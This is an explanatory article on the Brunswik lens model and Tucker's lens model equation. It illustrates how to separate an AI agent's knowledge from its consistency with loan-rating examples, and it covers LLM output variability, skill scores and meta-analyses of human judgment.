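# Separating an AI agent's knowledge from its consistency with the lens model

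## Judges, cues and outcomes: the idea of the lens model

The lens model describes how a judge uses observable information to infer something they cannot observe directly, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Psychologists developed it to study human judgment, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems. Its main use is to separate poor judgment caused by having the wrong rule from poor judgment caused by applying a good rule inconsistently.

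Suppose a lender wants to rate loan applicants for their risk of default. It gives each application to an AI agent, which reads the applicant's income, debt and number of missed payments and returns a rating from 0 to 100. The lender tests two agents on a thousand old loans whose outcomes it knows. The steady agent relies heavily on income and barely counts missed payments, although missed payments are the best predictor of default in this lender's records. It applies this rule the same way every time. The erratic agent weights all three facts as the records justify, but it rates the same application inconsistently, giving it 35 on Monday and 55 on Tuesday. When the lender compares the ratings with the outcomes, the two agents are equally accurate.

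The two agents can get the same score because it measures only how far ratings and outcomes disagree, and a bad rule can produce as much disagreement as random variation. The difference still matters to the lender. If it ran the erratic agent ten times on each application and averaged the ratings, much of the variation would cancel out and accuracy would rise. Ten runs of the steady agent would repeat the same mistake, always for the same people, such as applicants with a low income and a spotless payment record. Rating an application twice would expose the erratic agent, but it would not show what is wrong with the steady one. To find that out, the lender also needs the facts on which the agents based their ratings.

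### Brunswik's lens

Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist in Vienna and later at Berkeley, developed the lens model from his study of perception. A person looking at a distant object cannot perceive its size directly. The eye receives an image that shrinks with distance, along with other signs such as the object's clarity and colour, and each of these is an imperfect guide to size. Brunswik wanted to know how people nevertheless judge sizes fairly well.

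Brunswik's lens model has three parts. The *criterion* is the true state of affairs that the judge is trying to determine. The *cues* are the pieces of information that the judge can see and use, each related imperfectly to the criterion. The *judge* combines the cues into a judgment. In the loan example, the criterion is whether the applicant defaults, the cues are income, debt and missed payments, and the judge is the agent. A diagram of the model puts the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and then converge on the judgment. In 1943 Brunswik compared this pattern to "a bundle of light rays passing through a convex lens"; Wolf (2005) reprints the passage in *Brunswik’s original lens model*. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, credit the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider,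 who sketched it in private notebooks; Brunswik added the experiments and the measurement.

The lines on the left of the diagram show how strongly each cue is related to the criterion, which Brunswik called the cue's ecological validity. The lines on the right show how strongly each cue is related to the judgments, or how much the judge uses it. He argued that for a well-adapted judge the two should match, so that the most valid cue gets the most weight. The steady agent fails this standard because it almost ignores the lender's best cue. Cues also overlap. Applicants with large debts tend to miss payments, so an agent that neglects missed payments still gets some of that information from debt. Brunswik thought this substitution was essential to coping with an uncertain world.

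Even an ideal judge would make mistakes, because the same cues can accompany different outcomes. An applicant with a good salary and no debts may fall ill and default. Brunswik accepted that some error comes from "the organism as an imperfect machine", but he attributed more of it to the environment. He therefore measured success by *achievement*, the correlation between judgments and criterion over many cases, rather than by single hits and misses.

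The test cases have to be representative of real ones. Brunswik (1956) argued in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. A set of invented applicants in which debt and missed payments were unrelated would be a poor guide to how an agent performs on real applicants.

### Correlation and regression

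A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose four applicants receive ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the second and fourth default. A default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. The ratings differ from their average by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the outcomes differ from theirs by −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair gives 15, −5, −5 and 15, which average 5. Dividing by the typical spread (the standard deviation) of the ratings, 22.4, and of the outcomes, 0.5, gives a correlation of about 0.45. Applicants who defaulted tended to have higher ratings, but the link was loose. Adding ten points to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged, so the lender cannot use it to check whether applicants rated 30 default 30% of the time.

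Linear regression goes a step further and looks for a formula. Given a few hundred applications and the agent's ratings of them, it finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to those ratings, in the sense that the squared gaps between formula and ratings add up to as little as possible. With income and debt in thousands, the result might be:

rating = 40 − 0.3 × income + 0.5 × debt + 8 × missed payments

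For an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and two missed payments, the formula gives 40 − 15 + 10 + 16 = 51. If the agent's actual rating was 60, the 9-point difference is the *residual*, the part of the rating that the formula doesn't explain. The raw weights depend on the cues' units, so comparing them fairly requires putting the cues on a common scale first.

The *multiple correlation*, written R, measures how well the formula fits. It is the ordinary correlation between the formula's predictions and the actual ratings. R is 1 when the formula reproduces every rating and falls towards 0 as the predictions and ratings become less related. The steady agent has an R of 1 if its rule is a weighted sum. The erratic agent's R depends on how large its random variation is relative to the differences its rule makes between applicants. If the rule's ratings have a standard deviation of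 15 points and the random variation also has a standard deviation of 15 points, R is 15 / √(15² + 15²), or about 0.71.

The lender can run the same regression a second time with the actual defaults in place of the ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set the two formulas side by side, leaving out the constant:

judgment = b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + … + residual

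criterion = c₁ × cue₁ + c₂ × cue₂ + … + residual

The weights b describe how the judge uses the cues, while the weights c describe how the cues actually relate to default. The steady agent's ratings fit their formula perfectly, but its weights are far from c. The erratic agent's ratings fit loosely, but over a thousand cases the random variation largely averages out in the regression, so its estimated weights are close to c. The second regression has its own multiple correlation, which measures how well the best formula of this kind can predict default from the three cues.

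### From clinicians to an equation

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to apply the lens model outside perception. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the study at the centre of his 1955 paper. Ten clinical psychologists judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the judgments with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. A regression of the IQ scores on the four most valid inkblot cues had a multiple correlation of 0.479, so the typical clinician did about as well as a formula fitted to the true answers. Much of the inaccuracy therefore came from the limited information in the inkblot cues. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median rose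 to 0.64. Some clinicians, however, relied on cues that had no validity, and others neglected valid ones.

Hammond also fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a simple weighted sum of the evidence described the trained clinicians' judgments well.

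Hammond, Hursch and Todd (1964) and Hursch, Hammond and Hursch (1964) developed the statistical form of the model, working out how achievement depends on the two regressions. Tucker (1964) simplified their result into what is now called the lens model equation, which splits achievement into the judge's knowledge, the judge's consistency and the predictability of the world.

Encouraged by their success, Hammond and his co-authors wrote in 1964 that the clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to the regression procedure "both in function and in content". By 1996 Hammond was calling his emphasis on regression a sin, because the lens model doesn't require it. His later view seems right, and it applies to software as much as to people. A formula that reproduces an agent's ratings describes its behaviour, but the agent may have reached those ratings in a quite different way.

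Recent work treats language models, the programs behind most current AI agents, as the judge. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) fits the weighted sum to organizations and language models to see whether they weight the same cues in the same direction and by similar amounts. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the lens model to study language models that judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

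### Why an AI agent's answers vary

Kaufmann and colleagues note that people given identical cues often make different judgments. Few readers will find that surprising, but the same variation in a computer program needs explaining.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as such a model running in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. The model's output triggers an action, the result is added to the text, and the model runs again. A loan agent might fetch a credit file, calculate the ratio of debt to income and then write its rating.

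The most obvious source of variation is *sampling*. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next steps: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and refusing (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than a third of runs begin with something other than the top choice. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top choice's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%.

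A single different token can have large effects, because every later token depends on it. If it changes which tool the agent calls, the agent then works from different information. A loan agent that happens to mention the applicant's salary first may give a different rating from one that mentions the missed payments first.

At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should be the same every time, but in practice it often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell the researchers about the physicist Richard Feynman. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City".

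The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a very large number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. An answer can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the server is. When the researchers switched to routines that keep the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

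Differences this small matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing. But an answer takes many steps, and one changed token can alter the rest of it. With no remedy applied, 53.8% of the answers to a set of school maths problems differed somewhere between the two conditions.

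Some variation comes from changes in the agent's inputs rather than from the model. An agent that consults a live database may find a new entry on its second run. If a missed payment has reached the credit file since Monday, a higher rating on Tuesday is the correct response to a changed cue and should not count as inconsistency. To measure how consistently an agent follows its own rule, a lender has to freeze everything the agent reads, including what its tools return, before running the same application again.

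## The equation that splits accuracy into its parts

A lender that has fitted one regression to an agent's ratings and another to the actual defaults can calculate how much accuracy the agent loses through its rule and how much through inconsistency. The calculation uses the lens model equation. Tucker's simplification, the addition of the matching index G, appeared in a three-page note, *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964). According to Kaufmann (2009), in *Flesh on the bones*, Tucker's version became the standard one:

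r_a = G × R_s × R_e + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

Here r_a is achievement. R_s (consistency) is the multiple correlation for the regression that predicts the ratings, and R_e (environmental predictability) is the multiple correlation for the regression that predicts the defaults. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and C is the correlation between their residuals.

### Deriving the equation

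Each regression splits a number into a prediction P and a residual E. With the subscript s for the judge and e for the environment, every applicant has

rating = P_s + E_s

outcome = P_e + E_e

The derivation works with the covariance, which is a correlation before the division by the two standard deviations. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

cov(rating, outcome) = cov(P_s, P_e) + cov(P_s, E_e) + cov(E_s, P_e) + cov(E_s, E_e)

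The two middle terms, which pair a prediction with a residual, are zero. If the residuals of the default formula tended to be higher for applicants with more debt, the formula's weight on debt would be too small, and a slightly larger weight would bring the predictions closer to the outcomes. But regression has already chosen the weights that make the squared gaps smallest, so no such improvement is possible. The residuals must therefore be uncorrelated with debt, and by the same argument with income and missed payments. This makes them uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the three cues, including P_s. The same reasoning shows that the covariance between E_s and P_e is zero.

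This step works only if both regressions use the same cues and the same applicants. If the lender included postcode in the formula for the ratings but not in the one for default, the default residuals could be correlated with P_s, and the equation would no longer hold.

A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the next step is to find those. Call the standard deviation of the ratings s_s. Because P_s is uncorrelated with E_s, the covariance between ratings and predictions is just the variance of the predictions. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives R_s = SD(P_s) / s_s, so the predictions have a standard deviation of R_s × s_s. The residuals account for the rest of the variance, which gives them a standard deviation of √(1 − R_s²) × s_s. The outcomes, with standard deviation s_e, work in the same way. The two remaining terms are therefore

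cov(P_s, P_e) = G × (R_s × s_s) × (R_e × s_e)

cov(E_s, E_e) = C × (√(1 − R_s²) × s_s) × (√(1 − R_e²) × s_e)

Adding them and dividing by s_s × s_e gives Tucker's equation, with r_a on the left. Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, set out the linear lens model in matrix notation, also without standardizing the variables first.

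The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly whether an agent reasons in a complicated way or adds up points. Mistakes come from how people interpret the four terms.

### A worked example

Suppose the lender tests an agent and finds R_e = 0.80, G = 0.90, R_s = 0.80 and C = 0. (Real defaults are much harder to predict than this, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Its achievement is

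r_a = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576

If the agent's rule matched the world perfectly, G would be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.64. If the agent kept its present rule but applied it with perfect consistency, R_s would be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.72. This is G × R_e, which is also the accuracy of a formula that applies the agent's rule without variation. For this agent, the lender should work on consistency first, because perfecting it would raise achievement by more than twice as much as perfecting the rule. Fixing both would raise achievement to 0.80.

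The size of each gain depends on the other factors because the equation multiplies them. Perfect consistency adds G × R_e × (1 − R_s), which is 0.144 here. If G were 0.50, the same improvement would add only 0.08, because the agent would be applying a poor rule more faithfully. If G were zero, it would add nothing, and if G were negative, it would make the ratings worse. But as long as C is zero and G is positive, the relative gain is the same, and raising R_s from 0.80 to 1 improves achievement by a quarter.

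The equation also distinguishes the lender's steady and erratic agents, which were equally accurate. If R_e is 0.80, the erratic agent has an accuracy of 0.57, with a G of about 1 and an R_s of 0.71. The steady agent has the same accuracy, with a G of 0.71 and an R_s of 1.

R_e depends on the cues and the cases, and the agent can't influence it. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, illustrate this with a coin tossed in a locked room. Someone outside can be right only half the time on average, and we can work that out without knowing anything about their mind. Raw accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare performance across tasks. Suppose an agent's r_a is 0.60 on car loans, where R_e is 0.90, and 0.50 on business loans, where R_e is 0.55. The agent is more accurate on car loans, but dividing r_a by R_e gives 0.67 for car loans and 0.91 for business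 loans, so it uses the evidence much better on business loans. When C is zero, this ratio equals G × R_s, which Karelaia and Hogarth use to assess the human part of achievement separately from the predictability of the task.

G is the lens model's measure of knowledge. Kaufmann calls it error-free achievement, because it is the correlation the judge would reach if the world were perfectly predictable and the judge perfectly consistent. But G compares predictions, and two formulas with different weights can make similar predictions. Suppose default depends only on missed payments and an agent looks only at debt. If the correlation between debt and missed payments is 0.80, the agent's G is 0.80, although it never uses the cue that matters. Among applicants for whom the two cues were unrelated, its G would be zero. A high G therefore shows that the agent's rule works well for applicants like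 those in the test, but a lender has to look at the weights to learn which cues the agent uses.

### What the two formulas leave out

R_s, the consistency term, is the easiest term to misread. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes consistency both as how reliably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information and as the multiple correlation of the cues with the judgments. In the equation, R_s is the multiple correlation, which can differ widely from reliability when a judge follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum.

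Suppose an agent always gives a score of 80 to applicants who have both a high debt and a missed payment, and a score of 20 to everyone else. Half of the applicants have a high debt, half have a missed payment, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations describes a quarter of the applicants. The default rate is 50% among applicants with both problems and 10% among everyone else.

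| Applicant has | Agent's rating | Best linear fit to ratings | Default rate | Best linear fit to defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 20 | 5 | 10% | 0% |
| High debt only | 20 | 35 | 10% | 20% |
| Missed payment only | 20 | 35 | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 80 | 65 | 50% | 40% |

The linear formula for the ratings is 15 points off in every group. R_s is 0.82, about the same as for the agent in the worked example, even though this agent would repeat every rating exactly. Having each agent rate the same applications twice would show the difference, because only the random part of an agent's residual changes between runs.

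This agent's rule is also as good as the two cues allow, because it singles out exactly the applicants who default more often. The linear formulas capture only part of that knowledge, and the rest appears in C. Both formulas give the two cues equal weight, so G is 1. R_e is 0.35 and C is 0.27. The equation gives 0.29 for the linear part and 0.14 for the residual part, for a total of 0.43. A third of the agent's achievement therefore comes through C. The agent's achievement is higher than R_e, which is the limit for linear rules but not for every judge. Replacing the agent with a weighted sum fitted to its ratings would lower achievement to 0.35.

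A positive C can also come from a cue that the lender left out of the regressions. Suppose each application includes a letter, and the agent raises its rating when the letter mentions a lost job. If those applicants default more often, both formulas will tend to give them predictions that are too low, so the formulas' residuals will be correlated. The agent's R_s will also fall because a formula without the letter can't reproduce its ratings, so here too the agent's knowledge will look like inconsistency.

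In the worked example, C determines whether more consistency would make the agent more accurate. With R_s and R_e both at 0.80, the two square roots are 0.6 each, so the residual part is 0.36 × C. A C of 0.40 would add 0.144 and bring achievement to 0.72. The agent would achieve the same 0.72 by following its linear rule perfectly, because the residual part disappears when R_s is 1. If C were above 0.40, making the agent follow that rule perfectly would lower its accuracy.

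C is usually small in studies of people. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean of 0.05 across 259 judgment tasks. The mean was 0.03 where the experimenters supplied the cues and 0.13 where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, which suggests that those judges used information the researchers had not recorded. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many experimental papers that gave no value for C. They thought this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data, but it makes the low average partly an assumption. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann leave C out of their analysis because it is small, citing an average of 0.08.

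In a noisy task, C can be close to zero even when the judge knows something useful that the formulas miss. The agent that looks for debt and missed payments together has all the possible nonlinear knowledge, but its C is only 0.27 because most of the residual in default is unpredictable luck. C will also be close to zero if the judge's residual is random, or if the judge follows a steady nonlinear rule unrelated to the outcome. Kirlik and Strauss call C "model error" and Kaufmann calls it unmodelled knowledge. Kaufmann's name fits a clearly positive C better, since random variation alone would give a C of about zero.

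The lender can reduce the problem by improving the formulas. If it adds a cue to both regressions that equals 1 for applicants with both a high debt and a missed payment and 0 for everyone else, the agent's R_s rises to 1 and R_e rises to 0.43. Kirlik and Strauss point out that the two models need not be linear regressions, and they mention a version built from rules.

### Ratings that are too high or too spread out

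All the terms in the equation are correlations, so an agent that rates every applicant 20 points too high keeps the same r_a. The error does no harm if a lender only ranks applicants and accepts the best 500, but a lender that rejects everyone rated above 30 would turn away many good customers.

Allan Murphy dealt with this problem in 1988 in work on weather forecasts. His measure, the skill score, starts from the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between judgments and outcomes. When the judgments are probabilities and the outcomes are 0 or 1, this is the Brier score, which Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, describes as the usual measure for such forecasts. One version of the skill score compares the judge with someone who gives the average outcome for every case:

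SS = 1 − (judge's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always giving the average)

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who does only as well as the constant answer scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

Write Y for the judgments and O for the outcomes, with averages Ȳ and Ō and standard deviations s_Y and s_O. The constant answer has a mean squared error of s_O². The judge's is (Ȳ − Ō)² + s_Y² + s_O² − 2 × r_a × s_Y × s_O. Putting both into the definition and rearranging gives Murphy's formula:

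SS = r_a² − (r_a − s_Y/s_O)² − ((Ȳ − Ō)/s_O)²

The score is the squared correlation minus two penalties. The middle term, conditional bias, penalizes the wrong spread. The last term, which Murphy calls unconditional bias, penalizes the wrong level.

For the loans, a default counts as 100 and a repayment as 0. If 20% of the applicants default, the outcomes have an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 40. The agent in the worked example has an r_a of 0.576. If its ratings average 20 and have a standard deviation of 23, both penalties are zero and its skill is 0.576², or 0.33. Adding 20 points to every rating lowers the skill by (20/40)² = 0.25, to 0.08. Adding 30 points instead lowers it by 0.56, which makes it negative, and the lender would then get a smaller squared error by rating every applicant 20.

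The right spread for the agent's ratings is r_a × s_O, or 23 points. This is narrower than the outcomes' spread of 40 points because a judge with imperfect information should stay closer to the average. An agent with the same r_a whose ratings varied as much as the outcomes would have a skill of only 0.15.

Because of the spread penalty, inconsistency lowers skill by a larger proportion than it lowers the correlation. Suppose the agent's rule, applied with perfect consistency, would give ratings with the right level and spread, an r_a of 0.72 and a skill of 0.52. Random variation then reduces R_s to 0.80. This lowers r_a by a fifth, to 0.576, and widens the spread of the ratings from 29 points to 36, although the right spread for the lower correlation is only 23. Skill falls by more than half, to 0.23.

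The lender can recover some of that loss by multiplying each rating's distance from the average by 0.64, which reduces the spread to 23 points and raises skill to 0.33. It can also correct the level by adding or subtracting a constant. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, therefore treat the square of the correlation as a measure of potential skill. They worked with the anomaly correlation, which compares departures from the normal climate. Errors of level and spread are easy to remove once the lender has enough past outcomes to estimate them, but these corrections cannot improve the agent's G or R_s.

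### Adding the steps before the judgment

Kirlik and Strauss, who wanted to measure how well people using displays understand a situation, describe how researchers combined the skill score with the lens model. In 1990, Thomas Stewart replaced r_a² in Murphy's formula with (G × R_s × R_e)², leaving out C because it is usually negligible. *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) then split R_e and R_s into two factors each.

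They split R_e because a judge often sees the world through instruments. A submarine's sensors collect data from the water, and a display turns the data into what the operator sees. The operator's cues can be poor because the sea is hard to predict from any data or because the display loses information. In the loan example, the applicant's true income, debt and payment history may differ from the figures in the file. If the true facts would predict default with a multiple correlation of 0.85 and the figures in the file predict it with 0.80, the fidelity of the information system is the ratio of the two, 0.94. A lender with a low ratio needs better records, and a better agent would not help much.

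Splitting R_s separates how reliably the agent reads the cues (acquisition) from how reliably it combines them (processing). An agent may mistake one applicant's debt for another's when reading a table, then apply its rule correctly to the wrong number. Suppose a formula based on the figures the agent read reproduces its ratings with a multiple correlation of 0.95, while a formula based on the figures actually in the file reaches only 0.80. The reliability of acquisition is then 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, and the reliability of processing is 0.95. Most of this agent's apparent inconsistency comes from misreading, so the lender should first change how the agent gets its data.

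The full formula has seven components:

SS = (R_O.T × V_T.X × G × V_U.X × R_Y.U)² − (r_a − s_Y/s_O)² − ((Ȳ − Ō)/s_O)²

| Component | Symbol | Meaning in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | R_O.T | How well the applicants' true circumstances predict default |
| Fidelity of the information system | V_T.X | How much of that predictive power remains in the file |
| Match between environment and judge | G | How closely the agent's linear rule agrees with the best one |
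| Reliability of acquisition | V_U.X | How dependably the agent takes the figures from the file |
| Reliability of processing | R_Y.U | How well a linear rule on those figures reproduces the ratings |
| Conditional bias | (r_a − s_Y/s_O)² | Ratings too widely or too narrowly spread |
| Unconditional bias | ((Ȳ − Ō)/s_O)² | Ratings too high or too low on average |

Only misreadings that differ from one applicant to the next lower the reliability of acquisition. If an agent mistook every annual income for a monthly one, it would multiply all incomes by 12, the regression would compensate with a weight one-twelfth as large, and acquisition would look perfect. A nonlinear rule, even one applied consistently, lowers the reliability of processing just as it lowers R_s, so the longer formula does not solve that problem.

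Kirlik and Strauss warn that estimating so many components takes a large number of cases, and that researchers must be able to express the situation, the cues and the judgments as numbers. To measure acquisition, researchers also need a record of what the judge took in. A lender can get one by having the agent write down each figure before it rates the applicant, although this may change the ratings. With language models, researchers can also examine the model's internal state. Laubrock similarly divides the judge's side of the lens into how the model encodes the cues of a text internally and how it turns that representation into an answer.

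## What studies of human judges found about knowledge and consistency

Hammond and his colleague David Summers argued in *Cognitive Control* (1972) that acquiring a rule and controlling its use are separate skills. Psychologists had usually treated learning as acquiring knowledge alone. Hammond and Summers pointed to experiments in which people learned to predict a number from several cues. People could learn a rule close to the right one and still fail to follow it from case to case. In the lens model equation, G measures how well a person has acquired the rule, and R_s measures how consistently they apply it.

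If knowledge and consistency are separate skills, some conditions should change one without changing the other. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* found such a case. Nurses assessed patients' risk both from written cases and from physically simulated patients. They were less accurate with the simulated patients because their matching was lower. Their control was the same in both conditions, and their repeated judgments agreed just as well. Written cases can therefore make judges look more knowledgeable than they would be at a bedside.

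### Averages from 259 task environments

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled lens model results from 78 papers dated 1954 to 2006. The papers cover 259 task environments, each consisting of one group of people judging one kind of case under one set of conditions. An environment had 19 judges on average, who made 88 judgments each, and the papers cover almost 320,000 judgments in total. These counts and the results below come from their 2007 working paper. The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.

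Mean achievement was 0.55, mean G was 0.81, mean R_s was 0.80 and mean R_e was 0.79. At these averages, a perfect rule and perfect consistency would help about equally. Raising G to 1 would lift the linear part of achievement from 0.51 to 0.63, and raising R_s to 1 would lift it to 0.64. But a minority of environments with very low G pulled its mean down. The median G was 0.91, and the median R_s was 0.83. In a typical environment, people therefore lost more accuracy by departing from their own linear rule than by having the wrong rule.

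Across environments, however, G varied more than R_s (standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.14) and correlated more closely with achievement (0.77 and 0.52). People lost some accuracy through inconsistency in almost every environment, but how well a group did depended mainly on the rule it used.

Groups with better matching also tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.42 between G and R_s. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people who match the environment better also execute their judgments more consistently. They may be right, but few papers reported results for individuals, and each data point is a group average. Suppose loan officers who use a clear application form all learn good rules and apply them consistently, while those who use a confusing form all learn poor rules and apply them inconsistently. The group averages would be strongly correlated even if, within each group,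 the officers with the best rules were the least consistent.

Some of the correlation could also come from the regressions themselves. In a quarter of the environments, judges made 25 judgments or fewer. If an erratic judge rates so few cases, the estimated weights will be far from the judge's real ones, which lowers the measured G along with R_s. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.42 leaves the two parts largely independent, because differences in one account for less than a fifth of the variance in the other (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

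### Conditions that change one part more than the other

Comparing different kinds of environment gives a better idea of what each part depends on. These are averages from the working paper:

| Environments compared | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three cues → more than three | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| More than three cues: supplied → found by the judge | 0.67 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.75 |
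| Equal cue weights → steeply unequal weights | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| No practice → practice | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Novices → experts | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

Extra cues made it harder for judges to find the right rule but no harder to follow whatever rule they had. A plausible reason is that people reading a long loan application settle on two or three facts and stick to them. A loan officer who did this would have a high R_s and a G that depended on which facts they chose.

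Judges who had more than three cues and had to find or assess them for themselves showed better knowledge of the environment than judges who received ready-made values, but they were less consistent. For example, an officer who reads an applicant's letter may notice what matters in it but read similar letters differently on different days. The judges who found or assessed their own cues still had higher achievement, at 0.62 against 0.46.

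People had less knowledge and were less consistent when the cues had steeply unequal weights. Karelaia and Hogarth counted weights as steeply unequal if each cue mattered more than all the less important cues together, as when missed payments matter more than debt and income combined. They suggest that people start a task expecting all the cues to count about equally and each to add separate information, and that they do well when the task fits this expectation.

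Across all the environments, the predictability of the outcome (R_e) was almost unrelated to people's knowledge (G) and consistency (R_s), with correlations of −0.01 and 0.08. In the field studies, however, R_e had a correlation of 0.52 with R_s and a statistically insignificant 0.22 with G. So outside the laboratory, people were less consistent when the outcome was harder to predict, but their knowledge was not clearly worse.

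Such contrasts matter because about four in five of the environments were laboratory experiments. Most of these experiments used cues that were unrelated to one another, so they did not meet Brunswik's demand for representative cases. None of the field studies used unrelated cues.

### Practice and feedback

In 186 of the environments, people practised over several blocks of trials. By the last block they had higher matching (G) and higher consistency (R_s) than people in environments without practice. Both differences remained after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for R_e and C, though the evidence was stronger for G (p < 0.001) than for R_s (p = 0.036). Practice averaged 103 trials, during which G × R_s rose from 0.51 to about 0.71. The groups that began as the most consistent mostly stayed so, with a correlation of 0.74 between R_s before and after practice.

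Practice seems to have helped most where cues were highly correlated. In those environments, G × R_s was 0.83 with practice and 0.46 without it, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 where the cues were unrelated. The comparison for highly correlated cues uses only 25 environments, and the groups with and without practice did different tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

People who practise can receive several kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, a loan officer learns whether the applicant defaulted. Cognitive feedback describes the officer's own rule, for instance that they give debt twice the weight of income. Task information describes how the cues are actually related to default.

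Karelaia and Hogarth found that only task information helped after they controlled for people's starting level and the features of the task. It added roughly 0.1 to the improvement in G × R_s, but they found no reliable effect on the improvement in achievement. The raw difference was larger, with G × R_s improving by 0.35 with task information and by 0.17 with outcome feedback, but the groups that received task information had started much lower and had more room to improve.

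People learn little from seeing how their judgments turned out, because the outcome of a single case is partly luck. For example, a loan officer approves an applicant with an excellent record, the applicant falls ill and defaults, and the officer trusts good records a little less next time, even though the rule was sound. Every adjustment of this kind makes the officer less consistent and may also move the weights away from the right ones. Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in 1973 that outcome feedback could even harm performance in uncertain tasks. Other experimenters found it useful in simple tasks, such as those with two cues.

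### Experts and novices

Matching (G) averaged 0.68 for experts and 0.83 for novices, but the experts' tasks were less predictable and had a larger nonlinear component. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for R_e and C, the difference in matching was no longer significant, and experts were more consistent than novices (p = 0.010). Even so, the experts' achievement was no higher. If larger and newer AI models gain knowledge faster than consistency, their pattern is the opposite of the one between human novices and experts.

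This result has some weaknesses. Only 27 environments involved experts, compared with 200 for novices, and the regression did not control for the number of cues, which has a large effect on G. The mean of C was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). At each group's average values, the residual term of the equation adds about 0.06 to the experts' achievement and 0.01 to the novices'. Some experts may therefore have known more than novices in ways that G doesn't measure.

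A fixed set of weights also misses the ability to switch between cues, which was one of the abilities that interested Brunswik most. An experienced officer might rely on missed payments when the credit history is long and on debt when the history is short. A regression gives this officer one weight for each cue and counts much of the switching as inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge this problem. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* makes the broader criticism that researchers who fitted regressions ended up studying achievement and neglected the mental process that produces it.

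### Correcting for measurement error

Karelaia and Hogarth used the published correlations without correcting them. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Kaufmann and colleagues tried to estimate what the correlations would have been without several flaws in the studies. They excluded experiments with feedback or practice, reasoning that professionals seldom learn how accurate their judgments were. That left 31 studies with 49 tasks, many of them similar to real work. In one study, three experienced loan officers used seven cues to judge whether companies could repay a loan. Their achievement was 0.53 for 60 large firms and 0.58 for 59 small ones.

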